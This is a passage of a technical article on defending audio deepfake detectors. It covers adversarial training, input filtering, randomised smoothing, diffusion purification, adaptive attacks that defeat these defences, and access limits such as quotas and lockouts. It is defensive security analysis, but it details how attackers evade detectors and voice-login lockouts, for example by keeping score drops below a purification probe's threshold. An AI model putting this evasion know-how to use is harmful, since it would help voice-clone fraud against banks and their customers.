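Time stretching made Systems II and III call almost everything fake, as Proteus might suggest. But a high-pass filter, which weakens low frequencies, let 87% of fakes past System I, which still accepted nearly all genuine speech. *DeePen* did not check whether the clips remained usable, and a filter this strong makes a voice sound thin. An attacker could more easily explain background music, which let 41% of fakes past the same system.

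The same operation can also cause opposite errors in different detectors. Reverberation made genuine speech look fake to Resemble's detector, but it helped fakes pass as genuine in the 2024 study of room echo described earlier. An operator therefore can't assume that its own detector has the asymmetry Proteus found.

### Whether false alarms are the right way to fail

In its own summary of *Proteus*, Resemble AI calls this "the right failure mode for a security detector to have". It argues that a missed clone can lose a company money and damage its reputation, while a wrongly flagged caller is more of a reliability problem. This is reasonable for a voice login, since a flagged customer can log in another way.

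The argument is weaker for call screening. In the call centre from the first section, about 9% of alarms were correct. If 5% of its genuine calls came over lines that raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 20%, the number of false alarms would almost double, from 999 to 1,948, and only about 5% of alarms would be correct. Staff who learn that nearly all alarms are false may start to ignore them and let fake callers through, which would make the reliability problem a security problem too.

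In a court or newsroom, an attacker may want the detector to raise a false alarm. *Proteus* calls forced false alarms the detector's "primary attack surface", a more serious description than the company's summary gives.

A bias towards "fake" also does not show that the detector can recognise fake speech. If heavy reverberation raises the score to 0.99 for genuine and fake speech alike, the score does not distinguish them, and the detector catches the fakes only because it labels all such speech fake.

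Resemble tested its own product, chose the clips and withheld the settings, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. But it published a serious weakness, which few vendors do, and it retrains the detector on the chains it finds, so later versions may resist them. The experiment also shows that benchmark results are a poor guide to how a detector handles deliberate processing. Selvarajan and colleagues cite an equal error rate of 0.45% for a Resemble detector on ASVspoof 5, which includes Opus compression. Proteus may have tested a different version, but a detector can have a low error rate under fixed conditions and still fail badly on a few combinations.

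### Asking a person to listen

People also mistake genuine speech for fake, so a human reviewer may also get disputed verdicts wrong. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, which has the same lead researcher as *Proteus*, compared two versions of an online listening game. Players heard one clip at a time, could replay it, and learned the right answer after each guess. In 2021, 472 players recognised 72.7% of genuine clips and 72.9% of fakes. In 2026, the figures for 1,768 players were 64.1% and 71.2%.

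The study attributes the change to growing distrust of real recordings rather than a reduced ability to hear signs of synthesis, but distrust alone does not explain the figures. More suspicious listeners would have called more clips of both kinds fake, which should have raised their accuracy on fakes. That accuracy fell slightly, so listeners were also worse at telling real clips from fake ones, probably because the fakes had improved.

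The genuine clips had changed too. Some of those in the 2026 game came from In-the-Wild and ASVspoof 5, collections that did not exist in 2021 and contain more varied recordings, so harder clips may explain part of the fall. The players were also volunteers who skewed young, and all the speech was in English.

Even so, 64.1% is too low for listening alone to settle a dispute. If reviewers did equally well on the call centre's original 1,097 alarms, they would uphold about 359 of the 999 false ones and release 28 of the 98 fakes. They might do worse, because the genuine calls that a detector flags are often noisy or distorted, and the study cites earlier work in which noise misled listeners. Practice helped only a little, as accuracy was 67% in players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15 rounds, and it levelled off after about 20.

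A reviewer who has more than the audio can judge more reliably, for example by calling the customer back on a known number. For recordings that someone may later dispute, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends digitally signing the original file, and calls this the only trustworthy protection against claims that real media is fake. The signature can show that the original file hasn't changed since it was signed, regardless of how a detector classifies a processed copy. It can't help with the many unsigned recordings, and it doesn't prove that the microphone recorded a live voice.

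## Making the classifier itself harder to fool

Callbacks and signed files help once someone disputes a verdict. An operator can also try to make the verdict harder to change, by retraining the detector or by processing each recording before the detector scores it. These defences reduce accuracy, add computing time, or do both, and several perform much better against standard attacks than against an attacker who has planned for them.

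### Training on attacked audio

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the detector during training and teaches it to classify the altered recordings correctly. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a problem with two nested parts. The developer looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training recordings, of

max *L*(θ, *v* + *d*, *y*)

where the maximum is over all perturbations *d* within the budget ε, *y* is the correct label, and *L* is the training loss, which is high when the model is wrong. In practice, the developer computes a damaging perturbation for each recording, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss it causes. Each step of projected gradient descent costs about as much as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step attack makes training about eleven times as expensive. The finished detector runs at its normal speed.

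*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022) was an early application of adversarial training to fake speech. More recently, Uddin and colleagues retrained four of the twelve detectors they had attacked, using the same kinds of alteration in training and testing. After retraining, the two waveform detectors had an average equal error rate of 28% under attack, close to the 24% they had on unaltered audio before retraining. For the two spectrogram detectors, the corresponding rates were 18% and 17%. These averages include pitch shifts and filtering as well as computed perturbations, so results against the strongest attacks may be worse.

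The main weakness of adversarial training is that resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. In *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, Alavi (2026) showed this with the wav2vec 2.0 design of Tak and colleagues. Alavi attacked each trained detector with Malafide, the reusable filter described earlier, learning a new filter each time with full access to the detector's parameters. The study compared standard training with three alternatives: training on random filters, on a set of eight filters that kept changing to fool the current model, and on single-step adversarial noise about 30 decibels below the speech. The table gives equal error rates.

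| Training | ASVspoof 2019, unaltered | ASVspoof 2019, attacked | In-the-Wild, unaltered | In-the-Wild, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 37.2% |
| Random filters | 1.6% | 8.7% | 13.2% | 36.7% |
| Worst-case filters | 1.5% | 5.1% | 13.1% | 27.8% |
| Adversarial noise | 1.4% | 6.4% | 11.5% | 44.9% |

Training on noise helped on ASVspoof 2019, the detectors' training dataset, but made the detector more vulnerable to filters on real-world recordings. Alavi tried only one simple, untuned version of noise training, so a better one might do less harm. Training on worst-case filters took 6.9 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 4.4 for standard training. The finding that it works better than training on random filters is fairly secure, because Alavi fixed that comparison before seeing the results and repeated it over ten training runs. It beat standard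 training in four runs out of five. The attack did not limit audible damage, so some of the filtered fakes may have sounded odd.

Changing how the model is selected worked about as well and took much less computation. Developers save a copy of the model after each pass through the training data and choose one to use. Alavi usually chose by performance on fakes from generators the model had trained on. Choosing by performance on unfamiliar generators favoured much earlier copies. On a set of ASVspoof 5 fakes, this reduced the standard detector's equal error rate under attack from 47.4% to 18.3%, although the two figures come from training runs of different lengths. Training with worst-case filters and the same selection rule gave 19.5%, but the error rate on unaltered speech was 10.5%, against 5.1% for the standard detector. An operator should probably try better model selection before adversarial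 training.

In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) perturb only some frequency bands during training, to try to avoid losing accuracy on ordinary audio. They target the region where speech generators leave many of their traces, which earlier work places at 4 to 8 kHz. Their average equal error rate of 1.51% across three benchmarks was measured on ordinary fakes, so it does not measure resistance to an attacker, who can alter the other bands.

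Developers can also retrain on failures they have found, as Müller and colleagues do with the processing chains from Proteus. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) tests retraining on clips from particular voice generators, using 10% of each generator's clips for training and the rest for testing. The upper bound on the share of fakes missed fell from 50% to 6% for the generator Silero, but only from 33% to 20% for ElevenLabs. This retraining repairs known failures, and the operator has to repeat it as attackers find new ones.

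### Rounding and filtering

Other defences leave the detector unchanged and process every recording in the same way, in the hope of damaging the perturbation more than the speech. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, and a band-pass filter keeps only a middle range. Quantisation rounds each sample to a coarser scale. All three are fast and easy to add to a service.

Quantisation can erase a small change in silence, but in louder speech it preserves the change on average. Suppose the scale has steps of 0.02 and the attacker raises a sample by 0.005. In a silent pause, the sample rounds back to zero. In louder speech, a sample can lie anywhere between two steps, so the change pushes about one sample in four up to the next step. Those samples rise by 0.02 and the others stay where they were, so the average rise is still 0.005. The linear detector from the earlier examples adds up 64,000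 samples, so rounding would barely reduce the attack's effect on it. The protection that quantisation gives real networks probably comes from its irregular rounding errors, which disturb a perturbation tuned to one exact input.

Kayhan and Yan compared nine existing defences with their own. The table gives some of the equal error rates for AASIST when the attacker is unaware of the defence.

| Defence | Unaltered audio | Projected gradient descent, maximum norm | Carlini–Wagner |
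|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17% | 61.92% | 46.50% |
| Quantisation | 4.08% | 4.08% | 7.00% |
| Band-pass filter | 2.58% | 8.75% | 19.50% |
| Low-pass filter | 2.08% | 12.17% | 32.83% |
| Added noise | 9.83% | 18.83% | 41.42% |
| Randomised smoothing | 14.42% | 18.42% | 25.00% |
| Uniform diffusion purification | 4.11% | 9.17% | 5.75% |
| Adaptive purification | 1.83% | 4.25% | 2.08% |

Quantisation almost eliminated the effect of projected gradient descent on AASIST, but more than tripled the error rate on unaltered audio. On Res-TSSDNet, however, it raised the error rate under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 38.47% to 54.29%. A low-pass filter made RawGAT-ST slightly worse against the same attack. Kayhan and Yan argue that a fixed transformation can damage the detector's evidence of synthesis more than it damages a small perturbation. *DeePen* found that a filter can even help unaltered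 fakes pass, so an operator should test it on ordinary fakes first.

### Noise and randomised smoothing

If the defender adds random noise before scoring, the attacker cannot know exactly which input the detector will receive. This would not help the linear detector, because random noise hardly changes the score and leaves the attacker's calculated gain in place. Real networks are more complex, and noise did reduce AASIST's error rate under attack. But it also raised the error rate on unaltered audio, to 9.83% for AASIST and 24.42% for Res-TSSDNet.

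Randomised smoothing runs the detector on many noisy copies of the recording and returns the most common verdict. Unlike the defences above, it comes with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose that a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, more than half, gets the winning verdict. With two classes, no perturbation with an energy norm below

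*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the smoothed verdict. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The formula is easiest to understand when the boundary between the two verdicts is flat. The noise moves a recording towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed distance. If 99% of the noisy copies stay on the original side, the recording must be 2.33σ from the boundary, so a perturbation shorter than that cannot push half of the copies across. The proof shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any detector and any method of computing the perturbation.

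The difficulty is the amount of noise. Kayhan and Yan's attacker had an energy budget of 1.0. To cover that at *p* = 0.99, the noise needs a standard deviation of

1.0 / 2.33 ≈ 0.43

Speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05 would be almost 19 decibels quieter than this noise, and a detector could hardly detect the voice, let alone traces of synthesis. If the noise were instead 20 decibels quieter than the speech, σ would be 0.005 and *R* would be about 0.012, which is 1/86 of the attacker's budget.

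Certificates for other audio tasks also cover only small perturbations. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) certified 92.1% of test clips for a model that recognises spoken keywords, but the median certificate covered only perturbations about 66 decibels below the speech. Kayhan and Yan's energy budget allows a perturbation about 22 decibels below the speech in a four-second clip at a level of 0.05.

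Part of the limit comes from estimating *p*. Park and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per clip and allowed a 0.1% chance of overestimating *p*. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, they only show that *p* is at least about 0.9993, which caps *R* at 3.2σ. Their median certificate was at this cap. Classifying the extra copies would also slow the service down. AASIST takes about 0.03 seconds per recording in Kayhan and Yan's timings, so 10,000 copies would take about five minutes one at a time, though batches would be faster.

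A certificate guarantees only that the verdict stays the same, not that it is correct, so a fake that the detector misses can still have a large certified radius. Like other limits on perturbation size, the guarantee also excludes much everyday processing. For example, halving the volume of the four-second clip changes it by an energy norm of about 6.3, far outside any practical certificate. Nor does the guarantee cover fakes from a new voice generator, because they are not perturbations of an old recording.

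The certificate also depends on where the service adds the noise. Adding it to a spectrogram certifies the detector against changes to the spectrogram, but this does not translate into a limit on changes to the waveform. If the service clips or rescales the noisy audio before scoring, the certificate applies to that step and the detector together, not to the detector alone. Park and colleagues could certify 92.25% of keyword recordings without clipping and 80.05% with it.

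Smoothing needs a detector that already tolerates noise, as *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) points out. Kayhan and Yan used detectors that had not been retrained to tolerate noise, which partly explains the 14.42% error rate on unaltered audio. Another option is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. In most settings, *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) certified more recordings this way than by training the classifier on noise, but adding more noise still reduced accuracy on ordinary audio.

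Kushnir and colleagues offer a guarantee for ordinary audio processing instead. They apply a transformation to a clip thousands of times with random settings and use the classifier's scores to calculate an upper limit on how often it would change the verdict. For 99% of their 300 test clips, they showed that a random low-pass filter would change the verdict less than 5% of the time. The share fell to only 46% for background noise and 11% for room echo. Some of the other clips may also have been below the 5% threshold, because the method can overestimate the risk. But the limit applies only to random settings, so it does not protect against an attacker who searches for settings that change the verdict.

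### Several detectors at once

An ensemble combines the results of several detectors. If three detectors each missed 30% of altered fakes and their errors were independent, only 2.7% of the fakes would get past all three. But their errors are seldom independent, and an attacker who has all the parameters can compute one perturbation against the combined score. The service also needs three times the computation, and if it flags a recording whenever any detector does, its false alarms could nearly triple.

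In *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) use a language model to choose which detectors to run on each recording and how to combine their results. Across 15 kinds of everyday processing, the system averaged 91% accuracy, compared with 89% for the best single detectors. On eight datasets without added processing, it reached 95%, while two single detectors reached 97%. The gain on processed audio is small for a system that needs a language model for every verdict, and the study did not test perturbations computed to fool the system.

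A service could also switch between defences at random so that the attacker doesn't know which one will process a file. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations through one image purifier and tried them on eight others, including filters, compression and diffusion models. Between 58% and 96% of the attacks still worked. Random switching would not have helped much here, although the attacker's task was easier because they knew the classifier behind the purifiers. Adding detectors with different weaknesses helps an ensemble more than adding more of the same kind.

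In *SHIELD*, Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2025) attacked seven detectors with generative networks that alter fake recordings. The attacks reduced the detectors' average accuracy on the In-the-Wild dataset from 99.44% to 38.45%. Their defence, also called SHIELD, passes each recording through its own generative network and gives both the input and the output to another network. Genuine speech should differ clearly from its regenerated version, whereas an attacked fake should resemble its regenerated version because it already has the traces of a generative network.

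SHIELD averaged more than 98% accuracy on each of three datasets, even when the attacker and the defender used different generative networks. But the experiments included only three such networks and no attacker who knew about SHIELD. They also compared genuine speech with attacked fakes, so the results do not show how well SHIELD handles unaltered fakes. SHIELD may mainly have learned to recognise the output of generative networks. If so, it could miss a perturbation computed from a gradient, and it could flag a genuine caller whose phone removes background noise with a neural network.

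### Purifying only suspicious recordings

Diffusion purification adds random noise to a recording and uses a diffusion model to remove it. If *x* is the input, the noisy version at level *t* is

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x* + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · noise

where *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as *t* rises. A higher level shrinks the attacker's perturbation and covers it with more noise. The model then rebuilds the recording according to patterns it learned in training.

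Speech recognition can still work after purification if the words survive. A spoof detector also relies on faint traces of synthesis, which purification can remove along with the perturbation. Purification may be too light to stop the attack, or strong enough to let an ordinary fake pass as genuine.

Kayhan and Yan's method, Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification, adjusts the strength to the recording. They fine-tuned an image diffusion model on 55,001 spectrogram sections from both genuine and fake speech, so that it would learn to rebuild fakes as fakes. The defence then works in three stages:

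1. Purify the recording lightly, as a probe, and measure how far the detector's score falls.
2. Compare the fall with a threshold, set at the average for unattacked recordings plus a chosen number of standard deviations.
3. If the fall is larger than the threshold, purify the original recording strongly and score the result. Otherwise, score the original unchanged.

The second stage works because computed perturbations are usually fragile. Light purification barely changes the score of an ordinary recording, whether genuine or fake, but tends to undo much of an attack's effect. The probe flagged 93% of attacked fakes on AASIST and 5.1% of unattacked recordings. With that many false alarms, a flag alone would be a poor reason to reject a caller, but here it only triggers stronger purification.

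On AASIST, adaptive purification reduced the equal error rate under the strongest standard attack from 61.92% to 4.25%, and raised the rate on unaltered audio only from 1.17% to 1.83%. Quantisation worked equally well against that attack but reduced accuracy on unaltered audio more. With adaptive purification, the equal error rate under attack fell from 21.04% to 4.33% on RawGAT-ST and from 57.49% to 19.37% on Res-TSSDNet, but for Res-TSSDNet the probe also flagged 23.9% of the recordings that had not been attacked.

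On the development recordings for AASIST, applying strong purification to every recording gave an equal error rate of 24.4% under attack, compared with 9.3% when only suspicious recordings received it. Kayhan and Yan chose the purification levels using the same three types of attack they later used to test the defence, though on different recordings, so it may do worse against an unfamiliar type.

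The method is slow. With AASIST, an unattacked recording takes about 8 seconds on average on one graphics card, including six for the probe. At that rate, the card can process about 440 recordings an hour. An attacked recording takes 45 seconds, so someone could overload the service more easily by sending recordings that trigger strong purification.

The probe also detects score changes in only one direction. It flags a recording whose score falls after light purification, which happens when an attacker has made a fake look genuine. If an attacker has made genuine speech look fake, purification should raise the score instead, and the probe would not flag the recording. Kayhan and Yan studied only attacks that get fakes accepted, so a court or newsroom could not rely on the method to detect genuine recordings altered to look fake.

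*Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) trains part of a speech generator to evade detectors. The evasion comes from how the speech is generated, so these fakes contain no added perturbation to remove.

### An attacker who plans for the defence

From results like these, an operator might argue as follows:

1. Standard attacks get most altered fakes past the unprotected detector.
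2. With the defence in place, the same attacks nearly always fail.
3. An attacker who knows about the defence cannot do much better than these attacks.
4. Therefore the protected detector is secure against altered fakes.

Kayhan and Yan's first experiments support the first two premises for AASIST, but the third is false. In those experiments, the attacker computed the perturbation for the detector alone, but the service runs the defence and the detector together, and an adaptive attack targets the combination.

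Kayhan and Yan also tested an adaptive attacker, which runs each trial recording through the complete defence, including the probe. Computing an exact gradient through the purifier takes a lot of memory, so the attacker approximates it by treating the purifier as if it had returned the audio unchanged. Because purification is random, the attacker also averages the gradient over eight runs before each step. The results below are equal error rates after 20 steps.

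| Defence | AASIST | RawGAT-ST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.17% | 23.33% |
| Quantisation | 16.67% | 20.00% |
| Band-pass filter | 23.33% | 14.17% |
| Adaptive purification | 25.00% | 13.33% |
| Uniform diffusion purification | 26.67% | 14.17% |
| Added noise | 26.67% | 20.00% |
| Randomised smoothing | 32.50% | 20.00% |

On AASIST, the error rate with adaptive purification rose from 4.25% to 25.00%, compared with 16.67% for plain quantisation. The attacker had learned to keep the drop in score just below the threshold, so the probe flagged only 33.3% of the attacked fakes, and the rest reached the detector without strong purification.

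The ranking is uncertain because the test used only 120 fakes and 120 genuine clips. The gap between quantisation and adaptive purification on AASIST is ten fakes, and the gap between the best two defences on RawGAT-ST is one fake. The rise in error rate from 4.25% to 25.00% is too large for the small sample to explain. The defence still helps, since the unprotected detector had an error rate of 64.17%. But at the threshold where the error rate is 25%, a quarter of altered fakes pass and the service flags a quarter of genuine customers.

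A stronger attack would probably do more damage. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or more averaging could widen the gap. They used 20 steps against RawGAT-ST, although the standard attack on that detector had needed 100. Wang and colleagues also found that the approximation in the adaptive attack works badly on diffusion purifiers for images. An attack using it defeated DiffPure, the best-known of these purifiers, only 15.8% of the time, while one that took the gradient through a simpler diffusion purifier defeated it 63.6% of the time.

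DiffPure shows how much a defence's measured accuracy can depend on the attack used to test it. Its developers reported that the protected classifier got 71.29% of attacked images right. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned how they had computed gradients, and its attack reduced the figure to 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) reduced it to 45.83% by computing the full gradient, averaging over many random runs and taking more steps. In *DiffAttack* (2023), accuracy with a similar purifier fell from 70.64% to 46.88%, well below the roughly 65% reported for older purifiers that it had seemed to beat. Other researchers have since confirmed the pattern, and the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) concludes that attacks which follow the gradient through the whole purification process can break these defences.

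Keeping the defence secret makes an attack harder, but only a few types of defence are common, and Wang and colleagues' transfer results suggest that an attacker may not have to guess the exact one. An attacker can also easily include simple defences such as quantisation in a surrogate model.

### Testing a defence fairly

The attacker in the test should know the defence, and the tester has to check that the attack works properly. One check is to run the attack for more steps. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of defences for images of web-shop pages, continuing an adaptive attack to 180 steps reduced accuracy under one defence by another 15 percentage points, though the sample was only 20 pages. Another check is to compare the direct attack with perturbations computed on the unprotected detector. If those perturbations work better, the defence is probably interfering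 with the gradient calculation, and a better attack may succeed. In Alavi's check, the direct attacks were stronger, as expected.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that randomness in a defence can hide useful gradients and make a purifier appear more robust than it is. Averaging over many runs helps, but takes a lot of computation. The attack on a diffusion purifier in *Keep It Real* (2025) could process only 16 images a day on a data-centre graphics card. After 100 steps of the attack, the defended classifier got only 14.1% of the attacked images right. The computation required may explain why Kayhan and Yan tested so few clips, but a small sample and a short attack can both make a defence look better than it is.

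The test should include several types of attack. Alavi's noise-trained detector would have looked robust if tested only on ASVspoof 2019, but it did worse than the standard detector on filtered real-world fakes. A useful test set would include added perturbations under different norms, learned filters, chains of everyday processing, and unaltered fakes from new generators. If the classifier is used for evidence or moderation, the set should also include attempts to make genuine speech look fake.

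Testers should report errors on unaltered recordings at the threshold the service will use, and list missed fakes and false alarms separately. Kayhan and Yan give only equal error rates for their defended detectors. Where fakes are rare, as in the call-centre example, a small rise in false alarms can outweigh the benefit of a defence. The operator might do better to apply a defence that raises false alarms only to transactions where a missed fake would be expensive.

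Running times should cover attacked recordings as well as ordinary ones, because attackers decide how many suspicious files to send. A voice login may tolerate an extra second, but probably not the 45 seconds that adaptive purification can take. Quantisation adds almost no delay, and adversarial training adds none after training. These differences matter when two defences have similar error rates.

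The detector also has to be current. A defence that restores one of Kayhan and Yan's older detectors to its original accuracy still leaves it unable to recognise many modern voices. Alavi's detector is stronger but still had an 11% error rate on unaltered real-world recordings. The commercial systems that lead the benchmarks may rely on different cues and respond differently to rounding, noise or purification, so their operators cannot assume that these error rates apply to them.

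## Limiting what callers learn and what one verdict decides

An operator can also limit who may submit files, how many they may submit and what answers they receive, without changing the model or the audio. These limits mainly hinder attackers who learn from the endpoint's answers. They do little against a fake that passes on the first attempt, so the operator also has to decide how much a caller may do after a single "bona fide" verdict.

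| Measure | Attack it slows | Attack it leaves untouched | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified callers | Anonymous searches | Searches from fake or stolen accounts | Anonymity, and access for anyone who fails vetting |
| Quota per account | Long searches and model copying from one account | Searches spread over many accounts | Capacity during a sudden rush of clips |
| Quota per claimed identity | Repeated attempts on one customer | One attempt on each of many customers | Extra attempts on a bad line |
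| Lockout after failures | Searches and guessing at a login | Fakes that pass within the first few attempts | Access, if someone else triggers the lockout |
| Verdicts or bands instead of scores | Searches guided by small score changes | Boundary-following and attacks built on a surrogate | A precise measure of confidence |
| Delayed answers | Searches that need many rounds | Files prepared elsewhere | Speed |
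| Detection of similar submissions | Searches that make many small changes to one recording | Searches over new sentences, and single submissions | Service, when innocent clips look alike |

### Accounts and quotas

Identifying callers helps only if new identities are hard to get. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, point out that one attacker can easily pose as many callers by using fake accounts. Checking a company's registration and payment details therefore gives more protection than asking for an email address, which adds little.

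Strict vetting also excludes people who need the service. A journalist with a leaked recording may not want to reveal who is checking it. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021) warns that restricted access could leave organisations in poorer countries with few detection tools, although it acknowledges that open access might make the tools useless everywhere.

A login system can count attempts by device or by claimed customer. A limit of five per customer stops someone who attacks one account from fifty phones, but not the attack described earlier, which makes one attempt on each of many accounts. A limit per device stops that attack until the attacker changes devices. A bank needs both limits and an alarm on the total number of failures.

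### Choosing a lockout limit

NIST's digital identity guidelines for US federal agencies offer a useful benchmark for lockouts. They allow five consecutive failures of a biometric check, then require a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50 failures, the system must disable the biometric check. Both failure limits double if the system also tests for fake fingerprints or faces and meets the guidelines' requirements. The guidelines prohibit voice comparison, but private banks do not have to follow them.

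An attempt limit that suits fingerprints can be far too high for voices. The guidelines require that a stranger match no more than once in 10,000 attempts, which gives a stranger about a 0.5% chance of matching at least once in 50 attempts. An altered voice clone with a 3% chance per attempt, roughly the rate calculated earlier for the wav2vec 2.0 detector with Voice ID, would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts and a 14% chance in five. The 30-second delays would add less than 23 minutes to the 50 attempts.

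Resetting the count of failed attempts after a successful login can also weaken a lockout. NIST recommends the reset so that the real user's occasional mistakes don't accumulate. But if a customer logs in every day, an attacker could make four attempts between logins without reaching the limit of five, or 120 attempts over 30 days. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. A bank can prevent this by keeping a separate monthly count that a successful login does not reset.

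The lockout should disable only the voice login. Otherwise, anyone who knows a customer's details could lock the customer out of the whole account by deliberately failing the voice check. NIST requires agencies to offer a non-biometric alternative at all times, which limits this kind of harm.

### Scores, bands and delays

Zheng and colleagues argue that speech services can easily hide their scores, since legitimate users may have no use for them. Several of the commercial platforms they studied already returned only final decisions. The argument is sound for a bank's customers, but moderators have more use for a score, because a platform that removes clips automatically needs more certainty than one that adds a warning label.

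Coarse bands such as "likely genuine", "uncertain" and "likely fake" reveal more than a verdict but much less than a score. The tiny score changes that guided the search in the earlier linear example would not change the band unless the recording was already near an edge. But an attacker can follow an edge between bands in the same way as a verdict's threshold. Three bands have two edges, and one of them may be close to the fake's starting score.

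*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* mentions adding noise to scores as another easy defence. Adding fresh noise to every answer gives weak protection, because someone who submits the same file 100 times and averages the scores reduces the noise tenfold. The service can at least store its answer and return it whenever it receives an identical file.

A customer who can change the threshold freely can also work out a file's score by resubmitting the file at different thresholds. Ten changes are enough to locate the score to within about a thousandth of the scale. Moderators seldom need to change their threshold, so the service can require approval for each change.

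Delays work best when they limit the number of rounds in a search. If each answer takes 30 seconds, a search that sends 10,000 files one after another lasts three and a half days, but an attacker who can send files in parallel finishes sooner. If the service instead returns all results once a day, the attacker gets one round of feedback a day, however many files they send. SiFDetectCracker, the attack on silence and background noise, averaged 22.3 rounds, so at that rate it would take about three weeks.

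A bank employee on a call needs a verdict much sooner than a moderator reviewing old clips, who can wait a day. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026) notes that a verdict that takes minutes may help a forensic review but comes too late to prevent harm during the conversation.

### Detecting a series of similar files

Most query attacks submit many slightly different versions of one recording. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed using the history of submissions to detect the search itself, instead of judging each file separately. Systems of this kind generally work as follows:

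1. Reduce each file to a fingerprint, a compact description that changes little when the file changes little.
2. Compare the fingerprint with those of earlier submissions, and store it.
3. If it is too close to earlier ones, reject the file or ban the account.

Chen and colleagues' system kept a separate history for each account. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that this design assumes that the service can link each submission to a caller and that callers do not work together. Blacklight, a later system for images, compares every submission with earlier ones from all accounts. Its developers assumed that the service would clear the stored history once a day, and calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

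That estimate did not allow for an attacker who adapts. Feng and colleagues showed that attackers can learn from the systems' reactions which queries they treat as too similar, and use this to avoid detection. Against four such systems, including Blacklight, the success rate of the best adapted attacks rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. A service could give the attacker less immediate feedback by logging a suspicious series of queries and reviewing the account later, but it would have to test that approach against adaptive attackers too.

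False alarms are the other difficulty. Thousands of people may repost the same clip with different compression, and a moderation service will receive many of those copies. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that innocent submissions can be unexpectedly similar. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) studies how a broader definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary use.

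*Enhancing Stateful Detection* tries to separate attacks from harmless runs of similar queries by also examining how the scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous score, which leaves a pattern in the scores. Frames from a surveillance camera may look alike, but they are not chosen this way. In its best results, the method detected all the attack sequences with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system. It also withstood Feng and colleagues' attack, but that attack predates the method and so was not designed to defeat it.

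Even a 6% rate would be a problem if it applied to customers, because 60 of every 1,000 honest ones would come under suspicion. These experiments also used images. An audio service would need fingerprints that still match after cropping, recompression or a small shift in time, and it would have to protect the stored fingerprints as data about its customers' recordings.

### The same attack on three deployments

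Suppose an attacker has a voice clone that the detector rejects and searches for a version that passes. If scores guide the search, it needs up to 300 submissions, the maximum for SMIA, the attack on quiet parts of the spectrum. With verdicts instead, it needs about 10,000, as Zheng and colleagues reported for speaker recognition. The two attacks had different targets, so these numbers are only a rough guide to scale. The limits in the table are invented.

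| | Open demonstration | Paid interface for moderators | Bank login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Anyone | Vetted companies | Anyone claiming to be a customer |
| Answer | Exact score | One of three bands | Accept or reject |
| Limit | 50 files a day per internet address | 20,000 files a day per account | Five failures per customer |
| Score-guided search | Six days from one address, or one day from six | Bands hide most of the feedback | No scores to follow |
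| Verdict-guided search | Unnecessary | Half of one day's quota | Lockout after five failures |
| Main remaining risk | Practice for attacks on other services | A dishonest customer or a stolen key | A clone that passes within five attempts |

The quota barely protects the paid interface, because an honest platform sends more files in a day than the attack needs. Vetting and the detection of similar files matter more there. The bank still faces the 14% chance calculated above.

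The demonstration is the easiest to fix, because its visitors don't need to upload anything. It could let them play a fixed set of clips and see the scores. If the vendor wants to accept uploads, the demonstration can return only verdicts and run a different model from the one the vendor sells. The two models should not share a pretrained front end, or attacks may transfer between them.

### Why checks fail together

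A bank can require a caller to pass several checks, but the protection depends on whether a fake that passes one is likely to pass the others. The share of fakes that pass both a detector and a verifier is

P(both) = P(detector) × P(verifier | detector)

where the last term is the share of fakes passing the verifier among those that have already passed the detector. Suppose each check misses 5% of fakes. If the checks are independent, the last term is also 5%, and only 0.25% of fakes pass both. If the same fakes pass both checks, the last term is 100%, and the second check stops nothing that the first missed. Out of 10,000 fakes, 25 would get through in one case and 500 in the other.

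Checks can fail together even if they use unrelated methods. Suppose 10% of clones are excellent and have a 50% chance of passing each check, and the rest always fail. Each check then misses 5% of all clones. An excellent clone has a 25% chance of passing both, so 2.5% of all clones get through, ten times as many as the bank would expect from multiplying 5% by 5%. More generally, if *p* is a clone's chance of passing each check,

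average of *p*² = (average of *p*)² + variance of *p*

so the more the clones vary in quality, the more of them pass both.

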